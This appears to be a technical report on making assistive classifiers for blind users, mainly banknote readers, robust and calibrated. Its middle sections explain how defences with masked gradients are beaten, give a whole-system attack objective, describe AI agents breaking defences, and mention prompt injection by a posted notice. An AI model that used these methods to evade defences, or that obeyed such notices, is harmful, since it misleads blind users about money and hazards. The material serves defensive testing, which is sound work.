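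The methods used to attack a classifier can also make an object easier for it to recognise. In *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) define an assistive signal as a change that preserves the classifier's correct answer and raises its confidence in that answer. They make one by running an attack such as PGD with the correct label as its target. The signal alters the object and leaves the classifier unchanged, so it is neither an attack nor a defence in the usual sense.

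Adding such signals to 5,000 ImageNet pictures raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 72.5% to 81.2% without an attack, and from 6.2% to 71.7% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels). One other network, a version of ShuffleNet, became slightly less accurate on unattacked pictures.

The accuracy figures under attack are probably too high. With the signals added, MobileNetV2's accuracy under PGD rose slightly as the budget grew. At a budget of 0.04 it reached 72.5%, compared with 34.1% under the weaker single-step attack. A working PGD attack should do at least as much damage as a single step. The signals made the model so confident that the gradient may have almost vanished.

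Pestana and colleagues also designed patches and textures for 3D objects, using simulated lighting and viewpoints. They did not test the idea in assistive tools, but it could work well there because a central bank or food company controls the design of its own products and could choose patterns that simple classifiers recognise at any angle. But anyone can copy a printed pattern. A forger could put the pattern for a twenty on a five, much as forgers now glue on numerals, so the tool would still need to check the rest of the note.

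### Why defences look strong and then fail

Many failed defences, such as defensive distillation, only stopped the attack from finding small image changes that still fooled the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose an app rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the photo. PGD then has no usable gradient, as with a quantised model. But if an attacker raises a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56, its rounded value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so rounding makes the change five times larger.

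An attacker can easily get around the rounding step by running it as usual to get the model's answer, then computing the gradient as if the step weren't there. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws of the noise. If the model is overconfident, the attacker can use a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish, such as the DLR loss in AutoAttack.

Talluri describes an early study that found masked gradients in seven defences from a single conference. More recent work found masking even in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, with some batch sizes and learning rates. Talluri also describes a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so a good AutoAttack score doesn't prove that a model is robust.

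A fair test attacks the whole system and uses full knowledge of the defence. Suppose a reader cleans the photo with a random process c_r, rejects it if a detector's score D exceeds a limit τ, and otherwise classifies it with a model f. To make it announce the wrong denomination y′, the tester looks for a change δ within the budget that minimises

E[ L(f(c_r(x + δ)), y′) + λ × max(0, D(x + δ) − τ) ]

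E averages over the random choices in the cleaning. The first term falls as the model's confidence in the wrong denomination rises. The second term is zero once the photo gets past the detector, and λ sets its weight. If the tester attacked only f, the detector might catch every attack and seem far more effective than it is.

A developer can organise the test as follows:

1. List every step between the camera and the spoken answer, including cropping, cleaning, confidence thresholds and votes over several frames.
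2. Count an attack as successful only if the complete tool speaks the chosen wrong answer.
3. Replace any step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation for the search, but score the result on the real tool.
4. Repeat the attack from several starting points with more steps, and try attacks that use no gradients.
5. Check that accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows, that PGD does at least as well as a single step, and that an attack with full access does at least as well as one without.
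6. Give the job to someone who did not build the defence and would be pleased to break it.

If the fifth step finds a contradiction, the tester should fix the attack before reporting any robust accuracy. Pestana and colleagues' PGD results would have failed this check. Software can do some of the screening. Talluri's open-source framework includes more than 50 attacks and a test for masked gradients, and he reports that 92% of its warnings were correct on CIFAR-10 models. The framework can't test a cleaning step or detector the developer wrote herself unless she adds it.

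### AI agents that break defences

Until recently, adapting an attack to each defence took an expert days or weeks, which is one reason so many weak defences passed peer review. AI agents now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to write a program that produces images the defended model misclassifies. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 with cleaner code from a teaching course.

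In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their agents together broke 87% of the teaching examples and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 had the best individual result on the real defences, breaking 30%, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. The two models did almost equally well on the teaching examples, so results on those examples are a poor guide to how well a model can break real defences.

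Agents have improved a lot since then, and the share they can break today is probably much higher. However, the figures may overstate how weak the defences are, because some implementations may have used poor settings, and breaking one of those doesn't prove that the best version of the defence would fail. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones on standard tests of language models. The paper argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any defence. Its experiments don't cover image classifiers, but the argument applies to them too.

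A small company that can't afford a security researcher can now have an AI agent attack its reader before each release. Attackers can use agents too, but they still need a mark that works after it is printed and viewed through a hand-held camera. The developer should check the agent's work, since an attack may fail only because the agent wrote bad code.

Carlini and colleagues also found that they couldn't get most of the defences they selected to run within a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. A developer who picks a defence from a paper should expect the same trouble.

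### Choosing by device

An offline phone classifier has little computing power, and attackers can copy and study it indefinitely, so defences that act only during training suit it best. The developer could train one version with AdvProp and another with ordinary adversarial training using small perturbations, then compare both with the current model on blind users' photos and on marked notes. If adversarial training adds more spoken errors on ordinary photos than it removes on marked notes, she should drop it.

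A server can run several models, and its operator can change a defence within hours of an attack. The user still has to wait for the result, and every extra photo sent uses phone battery. Smart glasses have the smallest batteries, and their offline features face tighter versions of the limits on a phone classifier. Their cloud assistants can use the same defences as any other server model.

The recommendations in the table are judgements. The figures for lost accuracy come from general object recognition and question answering, because no published study has tested any of these defences in a working assistive tool.

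| Defence | Offline phone classifier | Server model | Smart glasses | Extra delay and battery | Accuracy on blind users' photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp training | Try first | Try for classifiers | Try for offline features | None | Up 5.6 points for EfficientNet-B0; protection untested |
| Adversarial training | Only if the loss is small | Same | Same | None | Down 15.7 points for ResNet-50 at 4/255 |
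| Randomised smoothing | Laboratory use only | Laboratory use, or shared files | No | 100 or more runs per photo | Noise training alone: down 6.5 points; no assistive test of smoothing |
| Random noise or light blur | Optional extra | Useful for an open VLM | On the server | Very small | Little loss on VLM tests; no assistive test |
| Diffusion purification | No | No | No | Very large | No assistive test |
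| Attack detector | Only if false alarms are rare | Worth testing | On the server | One more small model | No assistive test |
| Ensemble | Two small models at most | Yes, if they use different evidence | On the server | Grows with each model | No assistive test |
| Voting over bands | No | Still photos only | No | Up to 224 runs per photo | No assistive test |
| Robust vision encoder | Not applicable | Open VLMs only; test with false labels | On the server | None if the size is the same | FARE: no loss on VizWiz questions, but down 12 points on a general test of reading text |
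| Encrypted or hidden model | Yes, to slow attackers | Limit repeated queries | Yes, for offline features | Very small | No loss expected |
| Assistive signals | Only if the issuer prints them | Same | Same | None | No assistive test |

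## Declining to answer and helping users check

When a photo is too blurred to show whether a note is a ten or a twenty, a banknote reader can guess, or decline to name the note and ask for another photo. Declining, or abstention, takes the user a few seconds, while a wrong guess may cost her $10. No defence that suits a phone app stops every error, so the developer also has to decide how high the tool's confidence must be before it gives an answer, and how users can catch the remaining errors.

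### When to ask for another photo

Suppose a wrong answer is as bad for the user as taking C extra photos, and the tool's best answer has a probability p of being right. Announcing that answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C photos. Asking for another photo costs one. The tool should therefore answer only if

(1 − p) × C ≤ 1, or p ≥ 1 − 1/C

If C is 100, p has to be at least 0.99. At five seconds a photo, a user with this C would spend about eight minutes to avoid one wrong answer, which seems reasonable if she could lose $15. For choosing a tin of soup, C might be 5 and the threshold 0.8. For medicine, C might be 10,000 and the threshold 0.9999, and a developer would need tens of thousands of test photos to show that a tool meets it.

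The threshold can also depend on the answer. If C is 100 for a ten and grows in proportion to the note's value, it is 500 for a fifty, and the threshold rises to 0.998. The tool would then be hardest to fool into mistaking a note for a valuable one, which is the error a cheat would try to cause.

The rule assumes that the user takes only one more photo after a refusal, but that photo may fail too. If a refusal leads to r more photos on average, the threshold becomes 1 − r/C. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested an app that usually named a product from the first photo. When it refused, it did so about twice in a row on average. With r = 2 and C = 100, the threshold would be 0.98.

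Retakes also give an attack more chances to succeed. Suppose the app refuses 90% of the photos of a marked five, reads 5% correctly and announces a twenty for the other 5%. A user who keeps taking photos until the app answers will need ten on average, and half the time the answer will be wrong. If the app instead gives up after three photos and suggests another way to check, the user hears a wrong answer only about 14% of the time. The limit has little effect on ordinary notes. If the app refuses 20% of ordinary photos and the refusals are independent, fewer than 1 note in 100 will still have no answer after three tries.

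### Seeing AI's threshold and calibration

Oviedo and colleagues tuned Seeing AI's 2022 currency model for a confidence of 0.99. The rule gives the same threshold for C = 100, though they didn't derive theirs from a cost. They don't report the precision they reached or the share of photos that fell below 0.99.

Developers need to know both a reader's precision and how often it answers, because a reader can achieve high precision by rarely answering. Suppose one reader answers 900 of 1,000 photos and gets 5 wrong, while another answers 400 and gets 1 wrong. The second has higher precision, 99.75% against 99.4%. But if one wrong answer is as bad for users as 100 refusals (C = 100), the second reader's error and 600 refusals are as bad as 700 refusals, while the first reader's 5 errors and 100 refusals are as bad as 600.

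A developer can avoid some refusals by adding up the model's confidence across all classes for the same denomination before applying the threshold. Oviedo and colleagues gave each version of a banknote in circulation its own classes. If the model assigns 0.6 to the old ten and 0.395 to the new one, neither reaches a threshold of 0.99, but their sum of 0.995 does.

This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 99 in 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.99 are right. If only 95 are right, each such answer has an expected loss of five photos at C = 100, and the tool should have asked for another photo. To check calibration, the developer groups test photos by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The group above 0.99 matters most for a banknote reader, because it contains the answers that users hear.

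A common correction for an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by the same number, T, before the softmax. With two classes, a gap of 4.6 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.99. If T is 2, the gap shrinks to 2.3 and the confidence to 0.91, low enough that the tool asks for another photo. The ranking of the classes doesn't change. The developer chooses T using photos kept out of both training and the final test. A value chosen on sharp photos may be wrong for blurred ones, so she should check calibration separately for each kind of flaw, and again for new phones and photographers.

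Good calibration on test photos doesn't make confidence scores reliable under attack, because calibration is measured as an average over those photos. A taxi driver could try different marks on another note, checking each with the app on his own phone, until the app reads the note as a twenty with 0.999 confidence. The app will then nearly always misread that note when someone holds it the same way, even though it can still be right 99 times in 100 on everyone else's notes. A confidence threshold still helps against marks that only leave the model unsure, because the app can then decline to answer.

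### Comparing several answers

Waiting for several video frames to agree takes the user almost no effort, but a mark on a banknote can fool the classifier in every frame. Turning the note over gives the classifier different evidence, and an attacker has to mark both sides. If a classifier misnamed 1% of notes from one side, and errors on the two sides were independent, it would misname both sides of fewer than 1 note in 5,000. But some causes of error affect both sides, such as dim light or a new series of notes that was not in the training data. If these shared causes account for half the errors, requiring both sides to agree only lowers the error rate from 1% to about 0.5%.

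With C = 100, that reduction is worth half a photo per note, less than the extra photo it requires. With C = 500, it is worth 2.5 photos. An app could therefore accept a photo of one side of a five but ask for both sides of a fifty. It could also let users require both sides for every note, which would suit someone alone in a taxi.

A tool can compare answers from two separate models without any effort from the user, although perturbations that fool one model often fool another. Asking a vision-language model the same question twice is an even weaker check. Both answers come from the same encoder and photo, so a notice that misled the model once will probably mislead it again.

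### How often users notice errors

Hong and Kacorri's study is the most direct test of whether users can catch the errors that a threshold lets through. Twelve blind and low-vision people used a phone app at home to identify 15 groceries, including Coke and Diet Coke and two flavours of the same sparkling water. After hearing the list of products, they photographed each one until the app gave a name, then judged whether the name was right and how certain they were.

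The researchers had trained the app's model on 225 photos of each product taken by blind people. The app said "Don't know" if its confidence was below 0.4 or spread too widely across the products. Under the abstention rule, a threshold of 0.4 suits someone who would rather hear a wrong answer than take two more photos. With this threshold, about 24% of the names that participants heard were wrong.

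On average, Hong and Kacorri's participants noticed 49% of the wrong names, though some people did far better than others. When they repeated the task with all 15 products, the share of errors they noticed fell from 51% to 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement or decline. Participants decided faster the second time, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8.

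People's certainty was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain in 90% of cases where they accepted a correct name and 84% of cases where they accepted a wrong one. Most also said that finding errors was not difficult.

Participants caught errors when the name the app gave conflicted with what they could feel. Chicken broth moves in its container more than diced tomatoes do, so one participant knew when the app had mixed them up. Cans of the same size, such as sparkling water, gave no such clue, and another participant discovered a mistake only when the app called a second can apricot as well. US banknotes are all the same size and feel much alike, so they also give a user little to check the app's answer against.

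In interviews, the same people described how they used commercial apps, covering 20 person-app pairs. In nine of these, the person never checked the app's answers. One Seeing AI user said, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Another said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know." People who did check usually did so because a result seemed uncertain. A successful attack produces a clear and confident answer, so they would not have that reason to check.

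Hong and Kacorri compare their result with earlier work by MacLeod and colleagues, who found that blind people tended to trust automatic captions on social media pictures even when the captions were wrong and made no sense. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to keep a two-week diary of their use of a newer tool, an AI description app. Participants reported moderate trust, averaging 3.76 out of 5, and an average satisfaction of 4.13. These averages don't measure whether people trusted the right answers, which is what matters for safety.

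### Checking without a sighted helper

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people, nearly all of them totally blind, who used visual assistance apps every day or every week. Participants tested apps on familiar objects where a mistake would do no harm, checked the answers with their other senses, and switched between apps and devices. They also asked sighted people, but selectively. The study did not include people who had given up on such apps, and they may have had worse experiences.

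Participants in both studies saw checking as one of their own skills. Most of Hong and Kacorri's participants preferred to judge their photos and the app's answers without sighted help. Hong and Kacorri suggest that privacy may be one reason. A sighted helper who checks a bank statement or a medicine label learns what it says, and a cloud assistant sends that information to a company. Alharbi and colleagues point out that human help can also be slow or expensive. When an app can't answer, it should offer at least one check that users can do alone, because telling them only to ask a sighted person takes away the independence they wanted from the app.

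Some people still want a human to check AI output when the stakes are high. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Innovation for Access* (2026) examines AI-generated descriptions using a 2025 survey of 1,735 people, 1,070 of them with disabilities. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant who asked an AI tool how to use a medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The medicine came in a tube and was for the skin, but the same instruction would have sounded plausible for a packet of tablets. The participant now intends to "always confirm with a human". Another participant discovered serious mistakes in an AI reading of tax forms only after checking with someone.

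The wording of an answer affects how hard it is to check. A University of Maryland study found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific information they need (reported in Mirchandani, 2026, *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand blind users*). A user who asks about a banknote may have to listen to a description of the table, the lighting and her hand before she hears its value. Hong and Kacorri expect errors to be harder to find in long descriptions than in simple labels. *Say It My Way* (2026), also from Maryland, explores how blind users can control an assistant's answers. For a banknote, a good default would be to give the value and currency first, and other details only on request.

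Refusals can also be more useful than "Don't know". After more than half of the 216 refusals in Hong and Kacorri's study, the participant rotated the product to show another side. That is a sensible guess, but it doesn't help if the room is dark. Alharbi and colleagues' participants wanted better camera guidance, which some apps already provide. One person described a scanning app whose tone grows louder and steadier as the framing improves. A banknote reader could say "too dark", "move the note away" or "turn the note over", as long as the developer has tested whether those diagnoses are right.

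Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study also wanted to challenge and correct wrong results. A report button would help developers discover a mark that is fooling the app in several places, but only if users notice the errors. Developers should confirm reports before using them to retrain the model, because an attacker could send false ones. Users should also be able to report an error without uploading the photo.

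### Reliability cues

A reliability cue tells the user how much to trust a particular answer, for example "probably a ten" or "ten, 92% confident". MacLeod and colleagues recommended such cues years ago, but in 2024 Alharbi and colleagues found no commercial app that offered confidence ratings. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a December news report on a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, describes major commercial systems as still lacking both cues for individual answers and a way for urgent hazard warnings to interrupt other speech.

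Blind people disagree about whether confidence ratings are useful. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants thought ratings would save time by letting them dismiss poor results quickly. Others expected ratings to interrupt their work. An app could satisfy both groups by speaking only the answer at first and giving the rating after a second tap. For banknotes, though, the app should decline to answer when its confidence is below a set threshold, whatever rating settings the user has chosen, because an uncertain answer is a poor basis for accepting change.

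Assistants that answer in free text unintentionally signal how certain they are through their tone. ScienceNews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* covers a 2025 study by researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh on how such models can mislead people with visual impairments. In the article's example, a woman picks the box an assistant pointed to and later finds that it was the wrong one. Fluent wording is not evidence that the photo contained enough information to answer. A developer could ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but would have to test the calibration of those percentages, just as with a classifier.

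A confidence cue can make an attack worse. If the classifier labels a marked five as a twenty with 0.999 confidence, the app will add "very confident" to its wrong answer, and a user who might have felt the note again may not do so. A cue based on separate evidence is harder to fake. For example, the app could say that the printed numeral and the overall design agree, or that it has seen only one side. Unlike a percentage, this also gives the user something to act on.

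### Raised marks and currency readers

A tactile mark lets people check a banknote without a camera, a network connection or another person. US notes in circulation have none, but in 2008, after a lawsuit by the American Council of the Blind, a court ordered the government to give blind people meaningful access to its currency. In 2011 the Treasury approved three measures, which the Bureau of Engraving and Printing lists as a raised tactile feature unique to each denomination, large high-contrast numerals with different colours, and free electronic readers. The $1 note will get neither the raised feature nor the new numerals, because the law forbids changes to it.

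According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), the government had distributed about 117,439 currency readers by 6 March 2026. People had also downloaded two currency apps, EyeNote for Apple devices and IDEAL Currency Identifier for Android, 203,866 times by August 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download an app on several phones. A user can check a phone app's answer with a separate reader, and an attacker who has tested a mark only on the app can't be sure it will fool both.

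The raised feature is much further behind. The Bureau will introduce it first on a new $10 note, and said in its March 2026 report that the note was on schedule for production that year. The American Council of the Blind welcomed the news in its *Accessible Currency Update* (2026). But the Federal Reserve had said in its 2024 print order that production had to start in 2025 for the note to be issued in 2026. If production started only in 2026, the public would probably not receive the note until 2027 or later.

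Later documents don't settle the matter. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Report of Federal Reserve Notes Printed* (2026) shows that the Bureau printed no $10 notes of any design in July. The Federal Reserve (2026) ordered between 172.8 and 198.4 million $10 notes for 2027, without specifying the design. The Bureau's *Program Summary by Budget Activity* describes the new family of notes as still in development in the 2026 and 2027 budget years. At the start of September 2026, the March report was still the latest listed on the Bureau's accessibility page.

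The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* page lists planned dates for the other denominations: 2028 for the $50, 2030 for the $20, 2032 for the $5 and 2034 for the $100. Until old notes have mostly disappeared, a user who feels no raised mark could be holding a $1 note or an old note of any value. The $10 mark will be good evidence that a note is a $10, though wear could flatten it. A forger could also imitate the mark, but would then have to fool both the user's touch and the app.

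New designs also cause trouble for the apps. A classifier trained only on the old $10 note may refuse the new one or confidently name another denomination, so developers will need photos of the new note before it reaches shops. But the Bureau usually publishes a design only six to eight months before issue, to avoid helping counterfeiters. The Braille Monitor (2023) reported that even when leaders of the National Federation of the Blind examined the raised feature of the new ten, other paper covered the rest of the note.

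Makers of cash-handling machines get samples of new notes in advance to prepare their equipment. Developers of assistive apps need the same access, under the same secrecy if necessary. They could then add the new note to their models before its release and program the app to tell users where to feel for the raised mark when the app can't read a photo.

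## Setting and testing a reliability standard

A developer who has measured a banknote reader's errors, tested it against attacks and chosen a confidence threshold still has to decide whether it is good enough to release. An organisation has to decide whether it is good enough to recommend. EU and US laws affect who must test such a tool and who pays if it injures someone. But none of the laws described below sets a maximum error rate for identifying banknotes, so developers and buyers have to choose one themselves.

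### Article 15 and the tools it covers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal standard for robustness, but it applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers must also protect the systems against attacks, including adversarial examples.

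Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* doesn't give a number for "appropriate", but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial changes to a model's input from natural ones, such as photos unlike those in the training data. Accuracy measured on ordinary photos covers only the natural kind, so a provider who declares only that figure doesn't tell users how the tool performs under attack.

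Most tools that name objects for blind people probably fall outside Article 15. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, and naming banknotes or groceries isn't among them. Describing people might count as high-risk, because the list includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. Glasses that identify passers-by or their emotions could therefore face stricter rules than an app that might misidentify medication.

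A system can also be high-risk under product safety law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, says that systems used solely for user assistance or convenience, with no bearing on safety, are not safety components. That should exclude most banknote readers. But a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a developer can't avoid the definition by calling the stair warnings in her glasses a convenience. The glasses may still fall outside Article 15, because the amendment doesn't count outside assessments required only for reasons such as radio interference.

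The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for a disability. A banknote reader might therefore qualify as a medical device, depending on how the manufacturer describes it. Even then it would probably be in class I, the lowest-risk class, where manufacturers mostly certify their own products, so it would not be high-risk under the AI Act. Software that informs decisions about treatment is generally in a higher class and needs an outside assessment. A feature sold for telling a patient's tablets apart could be in that higher class.

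These classes may change. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept a December 2025 proposal to reform the medical device rules but added some changes.

Article 15 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Under the July amendment, a high-risk tool already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Retraining a classifier on a new series of banknotes might count as a significant change, so a developer should ask a regulator before relying on the exemption.

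The technical standards that the EU expects to fill in the details are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard for AI providers, on quality management, and are still working on the others.

### Accessible, accurate and hard to attack

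Disability law and product law impose different duties. A banknote reader is accessible if a blind person can operate every part of it with a screen reader, even if it misidentifies every ten as a twenty.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to listed products and services, including smartphones, online shops and consumer banking. It does not list banknote readers as such. The Act requires apps and websites within its scope to be "robust", meaning that they work dependably with screen readers and other assistive software. A supplier could truthfully call an app robust in this sense without testing it against an attack. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops and public bodies to serve disabled people, but it has no accuracy requirement for the app on a customer's phone.

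The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most commercial software and connected devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026, and to meet its main security requirements, including regular updates, from December 2027. It targets weaknesses such as insecure updates and unprotected data. It is less clear whether a sticker that makes a classifier misread a banknote counts as a vulnerability. Under the July amendment, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is treated as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A buyer should therefore ask to see the results of attacks on the camera input as well as the compliance certificate.

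The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective app can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. For example, a user who falls down stairs that her glasses described as flat ground may have a claim. Courts have to consider the specific needs of an app's intended users when judging whether it is defective, which should help blind claimants. A company can't reduce its liability merely because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. But the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a user who accepts a $5 note as a twenty because her app misread it would need another legal basis to recover the $15.

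The US Food and Drug Administration places electronic vision aids, which turn images into sound or touch for a medical purpose, in class I and exempts them from review before sale. An app with no medical purpose may not count as a medical device. A company that advertises an accuracy it can't support could still violate consumer protection law on deceptive claims.

| Law | Accessible? | Accurate or safe? | Resistant to attack? |
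|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not in this article | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, including adversarial examples |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Not its main aim | Yes, for the stated medical purpose | Yes, basic IT security |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | No | Yes for software; unclear for marks on objects |
| Product Liability Directive | No | Compensation for injury or damage from defects | Courts consider cybersecurity when judging defects |
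| European Accessibility Act | Yes, for listed products and services | No | No |
| US device rules, class I | No | General controls only | Little for exempt devices |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes, for shops and public bodies | No | No |

### Attack names, robustness standards and banknote machines

Technical bodies have published more practical guidance than legislators. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which classifies them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities and by the stage at which they happen. Marking a banknote so that a reader misidentifies it is an evasion attack, tampering with a training set is poisoning, and posting a notice that instructs a VLM to report flat ground is indirect prompt injection. Test reports that use these terms are easier to compare, but the taxonomy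 doesn't include a passing score.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) divides assessment methods into three kinds: statistical, such as testing a tool on a sample of thousands of photos; formal, such as proving that no small change to a photo can alter the tool's answer; and empirical, such as trying the tool in realistic conditions. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods. The series helps testers choose a method, but they must decide for themselves how robust the tool needs to be.

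A 2010 European Central Bank decision requires machines that check euro notes for reissue to pass tests with genuine and counterfeit notes. The machines sort notes into categories, including one for notes they can't clearly authenticate, which resembles a classifier abstaining. A pass is valid for a year, provided the machine can still detect every counterfeit known to the euro area's central banks.

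A phone could not pass the same test. The machine moves each note flat past several sensors, while a phone has one camera and is held in an unsteady hand, in whatever light there is. The tests also check whether a note is genuine, which a denomination reader doesn't try to judge. But assistive tools could adopt the expiry date and the growing collection of known attacks. If a tester finds a mark that fools one banknote app, she could add it to a confidential set that all later apps have to withstand.

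### Worst cases and probabilities

Robust accuracy under attack is a worst-case measure. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the answer stays correct when the change is random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for a classifier f and a photo x with correct label y as

PR(x, γ) = E[ 1 if f(x + δ) = y, otherwise 0 ]

where δ is a random change no larger than γ, and E is the average over all such changes. The distribution of δ has to be stated, because blur, noise and changes in lighting can give very different results.

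Probabilistic and worst-case robustness can differ completely for the same photo. In the earlier two-note example, a chosen change of 2/255 per input made the classifier read a ten as a twenty, while random changes of the same size had almost no chance of doing so. The photo's probabilistic robustness to changes of that size is practically 100%, and its worst-case robustness is zero.

Zhang and colleagues consider the probability of failure more relevant to practice, because many applications need only keep that risk below an acceptable level. Probability is a reasonable measure for camera shake, which is not intended to cause errors, but it is the wrong measure for an image file that an attacker has perturbed.

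A marked banknote needs a combination of the two. The cheat chooses the mark but can't control the user's hand, her phone or the light in the taxi. The figure that matters is therefore

max over marks m of P(the tool announces the false value | mark m, a random user, phone and view)

A tester searches for the worst mark, then estimates the probability by having many people photograph it. If she averaged over all the marks she tried, including the ineffective ones, the tool would look safer than it is.

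Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models of ten designs on seven image datasets to compare training methods for worst-case and probabilistic robustness. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds more than the methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. It also reduced accuracy on clean images more and left a larger gap between performance on training and test images.

This is a weak reason to use adversarial training in a phone app. None of the ten designs is a MobileNet, and random noise is a poor imitation of the blur and framing in blind people's photos. On those photos, adversarial training sharply reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network.

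One method in the comparison minimises the average loss over the worst share of cases instead of over all of them. Testers can adapt the idea by reporting results for the worst-served users. Suppose 27 of 30 volunteers never hear a wrong answer and the other three hear one in every 100 attempts. The overall spoken-error rate is 0.1%, but the rate for the worst-served tenth is 1%.

### Choosing a limit and testing it

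A rate such as 1% is easier to judge as a number of errors per year. Someone who checks ten banknotes a day checks 3,650 a year. With a spoken-error rate of 1%, she hears about 37 wrong announcements a year, or one every ten days. At 0.1%, she hears about four a year. Most errors would cost her less than $15, but if every error cost that much, she would lose about $550 a year at the 1% rate and $55 at the 0.1% rate.

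These figures assume one attempt per note. If the user retakes the photo whenever the tool abstains, and attempts are independent, a spoken-error rate of e per attempt becomes e / (1 − a) per note, where a is the share of attempts on which the tool abstains. With 20% abstentions, 0.1% per attempt becomes 0.125% per note, and the four errors a year become nearly five. A test should report both rates.

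A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes a large test. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance of n independent attempts with no error is 0.999ⁿ, and the tester wants this to be at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, if n attempts produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. About 3,000 attempts without an error therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A developer who tests her reader 100 times and hears no mistakes can claim only that it errs less than about 3% of the time, which would still allow over 100 errors a year.

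A test that allows no errors will often fail a good tool. A reader that is wrong once in 2,000 attempts has half the allowed error rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 attempts without an error. A larger test can allow one error in about 4,740 attempts, or five in about 10,500, at the same level of confidence. The same reader would pass the five-error test 57% of the time. A developer should choose the number of attempts and the number of errors allowed before testing starts, since otherwise she could keep adding attempts until the result looked good.

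The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but attempts by the same volunteer are often alike. Someone whose grip hides the numeral, for example, tends to cause repeated errors. Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's attempts are. Suppose ρ is 0.05. If 30 people make 100 attempts each, their 3,000 attempts are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an error rate below about 1 in 170. If 300 people make ten attempts each, the same total is equivalent to about 2,070, which supports an error rate below about 1 in 690. The second test is clearly worth the extra recruiting. The tester can't calculate ρ from a test with no errors, so has to estimate it from earlier tests or from the pattern of refusals.

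### A proposed acceptance test

The limits in this table are proposals based on judgement and the consequences of errors discussed earlier, not on any law or standard. The last column shows how many independent attempts a test needs if the tool makes no errors.

| Task | Highest spoken-error rate in ordinary use | Refusals | Under attack | Error-free attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming banknotes | 1 in 1,000 | At most 20% of first photos, and 1% of notes after three photos | Worst mark: chosen wrong value in at most 1 in 20 attempts | 2,995 |
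| Naming groceries | 1 in 50 | At most 30% of first photos | Report results for false labels and barcodes | 149 |
| Identifying medicines and allergens | 1 in 10,000 | No limit | Same, and never name a product from its appearance alone | 29,956 |
| Saying that the way ahead is clear | 1 in 1,000 near a hazard | Report the rate, and false alarms per hour | Must attribute any claim that comes from a notice | 2,995 |
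| Describing people and shared pictures | Report the rate | Report the rate | Report results for text and altered files | No pass mark |

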